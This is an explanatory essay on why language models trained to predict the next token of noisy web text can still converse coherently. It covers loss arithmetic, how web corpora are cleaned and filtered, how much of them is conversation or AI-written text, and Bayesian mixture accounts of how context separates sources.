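# Why predicting the next word of noisy web text produces coherent conversation

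## The question and the terms needed to state it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers train it mainly on text from the web. They compare its predictions with the actual text and adjust the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the actual continuation becomes slightly more probable. After enough rounds of this and some further training on example conversations, the model can answer a question, accept a correction and stay on a subject for many turns, even though much of the web text it was trained on contains no such conversation.

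Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, stated the puzzle in 2024, when Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. He wrote that the average web page is "so random and terrible" that it is unclear how earlier models learned anything, a remark Simon Willison quoted on his blog that June. The Decoder's *Research shows that high-quality education data is key to AI performance* included the rest of the remark, which says that one expects articles but finds data dumps, advertising spam and terabytes of stock ticker updates, with some diamonds mixed in. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that a random document from a leading laboratory's training set is "total garbage" and that the average example contains factual mistakes and nonsense. He added, "Somehow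 when you do it at scale, the noise washes away." These remarks are impressions from looking at samples, and they do not explain why the noise washes away.

The puzzle is older than chatbots. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, the model wrote coherent passages of a page or more, though it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

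*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) answers part of the question for recurrent neural networks, which read text in order and carry a running summary forward. It proves that training such a network to predict the next word well yields a model that continues unseen documents convincingly. No checking procedure below a fixed size can distinguish the words the model writes after a given opening from the words that really followed. This explains coherence over long stretches, at least in this type of network (current chatbots mostly use another design, the transformer). But the model comes to resemble its training text as a whole. If a third of the documents were spam, a model of this kind would write spam about a third of the time when it started from a blank page. It is therefore harder to explain how a model produces sensible conversation when such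 conversation is scarce in its training text.

### Tokens, loss and temperature

A model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Next-token prediction means training the model to give high probability to the token that actually follows. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that a chunk of five tokens supplies four training examples, because the model predicts each token after the first from the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are the context, and the model can use only them to make the prediction. People don't have to label the text because the correct answer is always the next token.

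The loss measures how badly the predictions went. For N predicted tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | context),

the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 contributes 0.693, and one to which it gave 0.01 contributes 4.605. Lower is better.

In a two-turn exchange, one person asks "Which month comes after March?" and another replies "April.", which we can treat as two tokens, the word and the full stop. The probabilities in this example are invented. A model without access to the question might give "April" a probability of 0.001, because few replies begin with that word, for a loss of 6.91. It might give the full stop a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, so the average loss over the reply is 3.80. If the model has the question and uses it, the probability of "April"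 rises to 0.9 and its loss falls to 0.11. The loss on the full stop stays the same, and the average falls to 0.40. The improvement comes from "April", the token that depends on the question. A model that ignored the question would also have to give "April" the same probability after "Which month comes before March?", where it is wrong. Using the question therefore lowers the loss wherever the training text contains replies that depend on questions.

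The same arithmetic shows why a model does not learn to ignore junk. Suppose one in ten people on the web answers the question about March with "lol" and the rest answer "April". A model that gives "April" 0.9 and "lol" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325 on that token. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 does worse, at 0.470. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of bad replies, and even then it is above zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says that the company does not expect a loss of 0 to be possible on real data and does not know what the lowest possible loss is. By its figures, GPT-3.5, which was the basis of the original ChatGPT and could converse fluently, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI measured both on its own internal code, so the figures can be used to rank the models but don't measure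 how well either one predicts conversation.

To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the pick. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the nine-to-one odds of "April" over "lol" become eighty-one to one, so the program may seldom produce a bad reply even if the model has learned it.

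### Base models and chat models

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a base model given the words "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" is likely to continue with working code. If the user instead asks the model to write the function, CSET expects no useful answer, because a request on a web page is not always followed by what was requested. CSET adds that a base model's output reflects the web, including its hate speech.

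Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it turns a base model into a chat model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, training on rewards from a second model trained to imitate human ratings, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. The loss figures above are for pretraining. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss describes the raw model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning (training on rewards) that follows.

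### Three kinds of noise and two kinds of filtering

Karpathy's complaints mix several faults that affect training differently. Random noise is text with no pattern to learn, such as garbled characters or hash codes (strings of digits and letters that a scrambling function produces). Training can't help a model predict a new hash, so a model can lower its loss on a hash only by memorising it. Karpathy told Patel that a model can recite a random sequence in full after one or two passes over it.

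Junk text is well formed but of little use, such as spam, boilerplate, and facts that nobody will ask about. Much of it is highly predictable, so a model learns it easily, but learning it uses training time and space in the weights. Stock tickers are a mixed case, because their layout is regular but their digits are close to random.

False statements are a different case because their form does not show that they are false. Raschka notes that the training objective does not directly supply labels for factual correctness. An isolated error gives a model little pattern to learn, but a popular myth repeated in the same form on thousands of pages is a regularity, and learning it lowers the loss. A coherent falsehood is a set of false statements that follows a consistent rule, and a good predictor should be best at learning this kind of error.

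"Filtering" also has two senses. In the ordinary sense, people filter the data before training starts. Hugging Face, describing how it built the FineWeb collection, defines this as removing words, lines or whole documents that make the resulting model perform worse. Low quality here means whatever lowers the model's scores, which may differ from what a reader would call bad writing. To make FineWeb-Edu, the company kept less than a tenth of FineWeb, which was already filtered.

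The other process happens during learning, when a network stores some patterns and leaves others out. To internalise a pattern is to store it in the weights in a form that the model applies to text it has not seen. The weights cannot hold everything. Patel estimated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, can store about 0.07 bits of information per token, and Karpathy calls what survives a "hazy recollection" of the documents. This average does not show which material the network drops, and the memorised hashes are a reason not to assume that it drops the worthless part.

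### The objective and the mechanism

A network trained to predict the next token may do so by means other than looking up which words tend to follow which. In 2017, as CSET recounts, OpenAI trained a model only to predict product reviews one character at a time, and its researchers found that part of the model had become extremely good at detecting whether a review was favourable. Knowing the reviewer's opinion helps to predict the rest of the review. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a similar example from arithmetic, in which a model needs some procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly.

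Language models can predict text by odd mechanisms. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks. They found that the network represents the position in the line as a point on a curve in six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. The essay draws an analogy with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, though not every human thought is about reproduction.

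Philosophers have drawn the same distinction. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argues that reducing these models to their training task leaves out much of how they produce an answer. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), call it the "Redescription Fallacy" to infer that a system cannot model some human capacity because its operations are merely statistics or next-token predictions. The training objective does not establish that a model has such a capacity either, and they hold that facts about a model's design, size and training data often cannot settle the matter without experiments on the trained model. The distinction matters a good deal for noisy text. If the mechanism were a plain table of averages, junk would appear in every answer in proportion to its frequency. A network that identifies the kind of document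 it is processing could store a great deal of junk and still keep it out of a serious reply.

### Four candidate explanations

There are four explanations. They concern different stages of building and using a model, so all of them can be partly true, and the open question is how much each contributes.

One possible explanation is that people clean the data, so the model never sees the worst of the web. If so, models trained on raw pages should converse much less well. Cleaning may matter, since The Decoder reports that models needed up to ten times as much text from other public collections to match FineWeb-Edu's results on standard tests. But those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and a model can lack knowledge and still be coherent. Karpathy's 2025 complaint was also about training sets inside leading laboratories, presumably after any cleaning the labs do.

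Another explanation is that context lets the model keep good and bad text apart. Every text has a latent source, the unstated kind of document or speaker that produced it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that the emotions, beliefs and goals of the people in a dialogue shape what they say, although the training data does not explicitly record them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) observes that a speaker's traits are fairly stable, so a model that infers them can predict that speaker's text more easily. According to Marks and colleagues, predicting a forum thread requires simulating its participants, including their goals and writing styles. On this view, training on spam teaches a model to continue spam but has little effect on its other answers. The same base model should then write better after a careful opening than after a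 careless one. OpenAI noticed similar behavior in GPT-2, which it called "chameleon-like" because the model took on the style and content of the text it continued.

Errors may also cancel when the model generates text. People who get a fact wrong often get it wrong in different ways, while those who get it right agree, so the correct answer can be the most likely continuation even if many pages are mistaken. Sampling at a low temperature then favours it further. Of the four possibilities, this is the closest to Karpathy's picture of noise washing away. Scattered errors should do little damage, but a falsehood that many pages repeat in the same form should survive.

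Finally, post-training may produce the ability to converse, with pretraining supplying only raw material. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much later training can add. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability that Anthropic uses. The index covers much more than conversation, and GPT-4o, the lowest scorer, was already a fluent chatbot, so the gap is weak evidence about where fluency comes from. Karpathy told Patel he was surprised that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model for following instructions, became conversational very quickly once its developers trained the base model on text that looks like conversation, and that it kept its knowledge from pretraining. If post-training created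 the ability to converse, a base model should be unable to do so. But Marks and colleagues report that developers have long obtained a rudimentary assistant from a base model with no further training, by laying out the input as a dialogue and, in one case from 2021, placing fourteen sample conversations in front of it.

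## What web training text contains and what is removed before training

Researchers can count how much conversation a model's pretraining text contains only if the developer publishes that text, and few developers do. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, noted that even companies that release a model's weights give at most a coarse description of its training data. The counts therefore come from open collections. Most of these start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name has gathered since 2008. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Closed models have been trained on it too. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), refined versions of Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the training text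 of GPT-3 and of Meta's Llama.

Common Crawl omits pages that require a login. It therefore lacks much of social media and presumably almost all private messaging, so the conversation in it took place in public.

Many of its pages contain hardly any text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined the crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 and found that only 58% of 194.9 billion page captures yielded at least 500 characters of main text. A random capture is often a login form or a navigation page, which may partly explain Karpathy's low opinion of the average web page.

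### What kinds of page survive basic cleaning

Earlier audits, such as *What's In My Big Data?* by Elazar and colleagues (2024), measured toxic language, duplicates and personal information in web corpora. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by kind, which gives a first estimate of how much of a corpus is dialogue. They began with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. They used rules to remove junk and then removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens, about 12%.

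They then defined 24 topics and 24 formats, where a format covers a page's style, purpose and origin. A large model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled 100,000 pages using their addresses and text. Running that model on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so the team trained a classifier with 140 million weights to imitate it. The classifier was trained first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 from the large one. The team called the tool WebOrganizer and ran it on every page.

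Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9% of the corpus, followed by product pages at 11.5% and news articles at 9.0%. Comment sections, which in this scheme include discussion forums, make up 8.3%. Audio transcripts, such as interviews and podcasts, account for 2.5%, question-and-answer forums for 0.8%, and pages of frequently asked questions for 0.4%. These four conversational formats add up to 12.0%, or about 24 billion tokens, so conversation is a minority of the corpus but not rare. People wrote nearly all of this conversational text, since the pool contains only crawls from before 2023 and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

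Spam and advertising pages make up 2.2% of the corpus, and pages that are cut off or behind a paywall make up another 0.9%. These figures look low compared with Karpathy's description. The total rises to 23.1% if junk also includes product pages, lists of site contents (7.9%) and legal notices (0.6%). These percentages describe the corpus after the rules have removed the crudest material.

Each page gets a single format, so a comment thread under a long news story counts as news, while the audio transcript category includes lectures and speeches, in which only one person talks. The labels also don't measure whether the replies in a thread make sense. Wettig and colleagues add that their categories do not capture misspellings or factual errors, so WebOrganizer gives an idea of how much junk text a corpus holds but not how much false text.

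### How far to trust the shares

The small classifier gave the same format as the large model on 91.8% of test pages, and on 80.5% for the format it handled worst. Both figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. Even on these easier pages, about 3% of the large model's format labels changed when Wettig and colleagues reordered the categories and examples in its instructions.

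Errors of this size matter much more for rare formats than for common ones. Let π be a format's true share, r the fraction of its pages that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of all other pages that it wrongly adds. Then

measured share = r × π + f × (1 − π).

Suppose that r is 0.805 and that the classifier's 8.2% of errors are spread evenly over the 23 wrong formats, so that f is about 0.36%. This is only an illustration, because real confusions probably cluster between similar formats. Under these assumptions, the measured 8.3% for comment sections implies a true share of 9.9%. The measured 0.8% for question-and-answer forums implies a true share of only 0.55%, because over two-fifths of the pages the classifier labeled as forums would be other kinds of pages. If the classifier had mislabeled no other pages as forums, 0.8% would imply a true share of 1.0%.

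The classifier is therefore accurate enough to show that comment sections are many times as common as question-and-answer forums, but not whether forums make up 0.5% or 1% of the text. The combined 12% is more reliable than its smaller parts, because a forum thread misclassified as a comment section still counts towards the total.

A well-formatted page can also contain junk. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label every line of 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a dataset that Hugging Face had already cleaned by rules. After the team reclassified doubtful cases as clean, 14% of the 328,472 lines counted as low quality. Formatting debris and errors were the largest group, at 4.0% of lines, followed by bibliographical references at 2.7% and promotion and spam at 2.2%. Two people checked 726 lines and mostly agreed with the model on whether a line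 was clean, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that discounts chance) of 0.73. The standard was strict, since it counted programming code and citations as low quality. Menu items and copyright notices tend to be short, so the low-quality lines probably make up less than 14% of the words.

### The steps of a cleaning pipeline

Most Common Crawl pipelines have similar core designs, according to *FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of the same name, documents a recent example in detail. The institute started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024.

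| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language detection | Spam sites, very short or repetitive pages, pages without English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences | 9.8 billion |
| Passage deduplication | Repeated passages within and across pages | 9.7 billion |
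| Selection by topic and quality | Low-scoring pages and surplus topics | 3.15 billion |

**Text extraction** separates the words of a page from the code that displays it. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, but Li and colleagues trained better models on text from two stricter tools. They chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as the other. The Olmo team also uses it.

**Rules and language detection** come next. The program first drops pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It then removes pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat the same text, or contain stock spam phrases. A small classifier identifies the language and keeps pages with English text, and a last set of rules checks individual sentences. Together these steps remove 84.6% of the documents.

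Near-empty pages and pages without English, rather than bad writing, could account for most of what is removed at this stage. In the crawls that Visokay and colleagues studied, 58% of captures had enough text to analyse, and a little over 60% of those contained some English, which leaves just over a third of all captures. The comparison is inexact because the two teams set different thresholds. Some rules may also remove dialogue. Henriksson and colleagues report that FineWeb's pipeline drops a document if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. This is a reasonable way to catch menus, but it would also remove a transcript of quick replies.

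Deduplication removes three-quarters of the remaining documents. The program first computes a hash of each text and keeps only one document per hash, which removes 67% of the documents. It then uses MinHash, which finds near-identical texts without comparing every pair in full, and keeps the most recent version of each. This catches articles that several sites have copied under different headers. Finally, it deletes extra copies of repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which removes 14% of the text but few whole documents. A popular myth that thousands of people have put in their own words remains, because the program compares only wording.

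**Selection by quality** uses a classifier that scores each page. The Olmo team divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands, then discarded the lowest bands and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The 3.15 billion documents that remain are 1.2% of the starting number. With repeats, they supply 4.51 trillion tokens, or 76% of the text for the main stage of training. Most of the rest comes from academic PDFs (13.6%) and computer code (6.9%).

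Li and colleagues kept a similar proportion in their own collection, cutting a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

### A quality filter modelled on chatbot answers

The quality classifier bears most directly on conversation. Li and colleagues built theirs, the DCLM classifier, with fastText, a simple program that scores a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages already cleaned by rules. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

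The classifier then scored every page, and the team kept the top 10%. They also tried Wikipedia, books and other conventional sources of good prose as positive examples, but chose the instruction data because it led to higher test scores.

Wettig and colleagues say this reference set is mostly GPT-4 conversations. The filter selects web pages whose wording resembles those conversations, but doesn't add the conversations themselves to the training text. Because it looks only at single words and adjacent pairs, it can't check whether an answer fits its question. It still changes the mix of formats a good deal. Wettig and colleagues applied it to their 200 billion tokens and kept the best-scoring 30 billion. They did the same with the FineWeb-Edu filter, which imitates a Llama model's ratings of educational value.

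| Format | Share before filtering (%) | After FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | After DCLM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Spam and advertising | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Truncated pages | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

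The share of the four conversational formats rises from 12.0% to 21.0% under the DCLM filter and falls to 7.8% under FineWeb-Edu. The same format classifier labelled all three sets of pages, so its errors could produce a rise this large only if they were concentrated on the pages the filter kept. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, also reports that the DCLM data has more conversational styles and FineWeb-Edu more educational material. The model's developers mixed the two.

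"Chat-like" only loosely describes what the DCLM filter selects, however. The filter also nearly triples the share of creative writing, from 1.9% to 5.4%, and more than halves the share of customer-support pages, although many chatbots do something close to customer support.

Later filters rely even more on the output of older language models to select human writing for training new ones. The Olmo team kept the two sources of good examples from the DCLM classifier and added UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with chatbots. For *GneissWeb* (2025), another open collection, Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, wrote 190,000 of the 200,000 documents used as good examples.

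### AI-written pages

Since 2022, chatbots have also written a growing share of the web. Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for each detector's false alarms and misses. They estimate that about 24% of pages with enough text to analyze contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. For English-only pages, the estimate was 32.8%.

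In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on a much lower share of pages, 10% of those in English from July 2026. Both teams used a detector called Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for those it missed, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a threefold difference between two samples of the same archive, a month apart, suggests more uncertainty than the range of 22.9% to 24.4% that Visokay and colleagues give for their overall estimate.

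Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. This figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which are not a random selection and make up 10% to 15% of each sample, according to the Pew Research Center.

All of these figures describe the raw crawl, and training sets use older crawls. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues give imply that the AI share was about 11% in January 2025, and Olmo 3's pool stops just before then. Most of the pool's 104 snapshots are older than ChatGPT, so its overall AI share should be well below 11%. A filter modelled on chatbot answers might raise that share by keeping AI-written pages more often than others, but neither team measured the share after filtering.

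AI-written pages are also not necessarily conversations. A chatbot that writes a business's home page, for example, produces fluent advertising. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the least-linked parts of the web, where Visokay and colleagues found small businesses and personal sites, including a dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor.

### Conversations that developers add

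Developers also put questions, instructions and chats into the training text on purpose. The Olmo team kept such material out of the main stage of pretraining, partly because there was too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens and partly because it has an outsized effect on test scores, which would have made other data hard to compare. They added it in a second stage, which they call midtraining, with the same task of predicting the next token. This stage used 100 billion tokens, of which

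- 13.9% were synthetic questions and answers, including Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as multiple-choice questions;
- 8.3% were synthetic reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step;
- 6.1% were instructions with responses, some of them from the post-training data of an earlier model.

Ordinary web pages made up only 27.5%, and most of the remainder was mathematics and code. The team joined the messages in the post-training examples with blank lines and left out the special markers that chat models use, so the exchanges were formatted like any other text. They call the result a base model, although its training included about 6 billion tokens of instructions and responses. If 12% of the 4.51 trillion web tokens in the main stage were human conversation, as in WebOrganizer's corpus, that would be about 90 times the amount of instruction data. But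 a comment thread is a much poorer example of how an assistant replies than an instruction with its response.

Other developers rewrite web pages instead of writing new examples. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes earlier work that paraphrased pages as questions and answers and trained models on the originals and paraphrases together. The paper's own method produces enough general-purpose synthetic text to mix with web text in equal amounts.

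Much less is known about the training text of closed models. In a rare disclosure, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) states that the production assistant training data in one of its experiments was not part of the pretraining text of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It remains unclear what other conversations that text included.

### How raw the training text is

Every recent language model whose data is public was trained on selected text rather than the raw internet. Olmo 3's developers used about one document in eighty, repeated the ones that scored best, and finished with a training stage in which ordinary web pages were a minority. The label "base model" is now a poor indication of what a model was trained on, so researchers need a model whose corpus they can inspect to test whether conversation can arise without chat data.

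The text that remains is still noisier than the one-in-eighty figure might suggest. Most of what the pipelines remove is probably duplicates, near-empty pages and text in foreign languages, and removing these does little to make the remaining English more sensible. After rule-based filtering and deduplication, nearly a quarter of WebOrganizer's corpus was still product pages, listings, spam and similar text. Quality filters cut that share sharply, to about 6% for DCLM, but they select by style and don't check whether a page is true.

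The counts also make coherent conversation less puzzling, because roughly an eighth of the cleaned text already contained people talking to each other before any filter selected for chat. Chatbot-based filters and synthetic instructions may make current models converse better, but they can't explain GPT-2's coherence, because GPT-2 predates both.

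## What theory says about learning from a mixture of good and bad text

Because of the loss it is trained on, a good next-token predictor does not blend all its training text into one average. Such blending would put junk into every reply.

### How context separates the sources

Suppose that every document comes from one of several sources, such as a support forum or a spam site, and that source s supplies a share π(s) of the training text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. In a mixture, the true frequency of a next token after some context is

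p(next | context) = Σ p(s | context) × p(next | context, s),

where the sum runs over the sources. The factor p(next | context, s) is the best prediction for source s alone. The factor p(s | context) is the probability that source s produced the context, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to π(s) × p(context | s).

The best predictor therefore takes a weighted average over its sources, and the weights change after every token. With no context, the weights are the sources' shares of the corpus, which is why the kind of model in Cao and Vempala's proof would produce spam about as often as spam appears in its training text. A little context can change the weights enormously.

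In a corpus that is 10% coherent dialogue and 90% other text, the odds of dialogue start at 1 to 9. If each token of the context is twice as likely in dialogue as in the other text, each token doubles the odds. After four tokens they are 16 to 9 in favour of dialogue, and after ten they are 1,024 to 9, a probability of 99.1%. If the other text would then continue with an advertising phrase 5% of the time and dialogue never would, a predictor that kept the original 10/90 weights would give that phrase a probability of 4.5%, while one that used the updated odds would give it about 0.04%.

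The share of dialogue in the corpus matters little. If it were 1% instead of 10%, ten tokens that were each twice as likely in dialogue would still bring the probability of dialogue to 91%, and three or four more would make up the difference. (The formula assumes that the model has already learned to predict dialogue well, which requires enough examples of it.) The strength of the evidence from each token matters far more. With a 10% share, if each token were only 10% likelier in dialogue, the probability after ten tokens would be 22%, and it would take 72 tokens to reach 99%.

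When good and bad text follow the same context, the weights on the possible sources do not change. In the earlier example, one person in ten answers a question about the months with "lol". If the jokers and the serious people read the same question on the same forum, nothing before the reply distinguishes them, so the best predictor assigns "lol" a probability of 10%. Source inference can remove junk that is recognizable from the start, but not a bad answer in a place where good answers usually appear.

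The same arithmetic can also make text less coherent, because a model's own output becomes part of its context. If the odds are 1,024 to 9 in favor of dialogue, one stray token that is twenty times as likely in junk as in dialogue cuts them to about 6 to 1. A second such token lowers the probability of dialogue to 22%, and the best prediction is mostly more junk. A long stretch of sensible conversation gives more protection because it adds more evidence for dialogue.

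### Authors and concepts as hidden sources

The source can also be an author with particular beliefs. Andreas (2022) tested this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network to predict them, without labeling who wrote each one.

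The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but the network learned to write each article as a single author would. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. Without steering, the network still wrote like the unreliable authors about a third of the time, as the mixture formula predicts when there is no preceding text.

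Andreas argued that web text has a similar structure, since people contradict each other but most individual documents are coherent, at least locally. A coherent document can still be false. To predict well, a model that has just written "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" must continue with what someone of that opinion would say. It keeps a crank's essay consistent through the same inference that keeps spam out of a serious reply.

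Real models make this inference imperfectly. In one of Andreas's examples, a version of GPT-3 continued a sentence about a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died by writing that the mother always made it for them as a child. The model chose the most likely token at every step, so random sampling can't explain the contradiction.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In this theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a biography, and predicting the document well requires working out the concept. Mathematically,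 the concept sets the probabilities of moving between the hidden states that generate the words (a hidden Markov model).

A prompt made of examples is an odd document, because no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the best predictor nevertheless settles on the right answer as examples accumulate, provided that for every rival concept

evidence per example against the rival > error from the unnatural joins between examples.

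The left-hand side adds up, over the example's tokens, how much the rival's predictions differ from the true ones. The condition is the doubling argument with a penalty for strange formatting. Longer examples make it easier to meet because they provide more evidence while the penalty stays fixed. A dialogue laid out as a prompt for a base model is also an unusual document, and a similar condition may explain why such prompts still work.

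A test of the theory used an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, built from five concepts. Networks trained on it did better with more examples in the prompt and with longer ones. Extra examples did not help when the training text contained only one concept, or when it moved between states at random, even though in the random case the network had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. To learn from examples in the prompt, the network needed training text from a mixture of sources that were each consistent. This suggests that a network trained on one clean source might learn this skill less well than one trained on a mixture.

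Prompts based on concepts missing from the training text also failed. For conversation, this would mean that a model can imitate a speaker only if its training text included someone similar enough.

### How close real networks come to the ideal

The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. In their experiments, however, reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Two larger transformers reached the same loss of 1.33 but answered 81% and 85% of the test prompts correctly, although the margins of error overlap. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

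Researchers can check whether a finite network comes near the ideal if they design the sources themselves and can compute the best possible prediction. Feder and Urbanke (2026) did this with small transformers in *Learning Source Structure*. They drew new parameters for the source of each sequence, so the network could not memorise the sources and had to infer each one from its sequence. The ideal predictor was given the family of sources and how often each parameter setting occurred, but not the parameters used for a particular sequence.

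In their closest case to a mixed corpus, each sequence came from one of three families, chosen with equal probability and never labelled. After four tokens, the loss of two-layer transformers was about 0.02 bits per token higher than that of the ideal predictor. For four-layer transformers trained on the same sequences, the gap was only 0.003 to 0.005 bits. Even a very small network therefore comes close to the correct weighting when the families differ visibly.

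Hidden structure was harder to learn. In another test, each token stood for a pair of independent symbols, and the code linking tokens to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer networks had an excess loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, compared with a predictor that knew everything about the source. A method that ignored the pairs did slightly better, at 0.124 bits. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040, against 0.038 for the ideal predictor. A speaker's beliefs or purposes are presumably more like this hidden code than like a visible format, so small models should match a forum's layout well before they can keep a speaker consistent.

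Feder and Urbanke also tested a source from outside the training family by scrambling the token labels. In the more strongly patterned version, the transformer still incurred 2.31 extra bits of loss per token after 1,024 tokens, and the ideal predictor for the training family incurred 2.30. More context could not help, because every explanation available to either predictor was wrong. A learner that is ideal for the kinds of text it has learned from can therefore predict other kinds poorly.

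Nobody can compute the ideal prediction for ordinary language, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out, so behaviour that resembles source inference might come from learned rules of thumb. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a layer's internal state already carries the right information about the task, two more transformer blocks can turn it into nearly the ideal mixture. The theorem does not show that training finds this solution. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looks for similar internal structures in full-size language models, but explicitly does not claim that those models compute the true probabilities. The mixture formula is best read as describing what a low loss rewards. Training puts strong pressure on large models to approximate it, but the size of their error on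 web text is unknown.

### Why unpredictable text leaves little behind

Source inference can keep junk out of a reply, but the model may still have to store the junk to predict it. The space this takes depends on whether the junk contains a pattern. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to measure this.

Their starting point is the two-part code, an old idea from the theory of data compression. To send a dataset to someone, first send a program that predicts it, then send whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the exact data. The total cost in bits is

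length of the program + expected value of log₂ 1/P(data),

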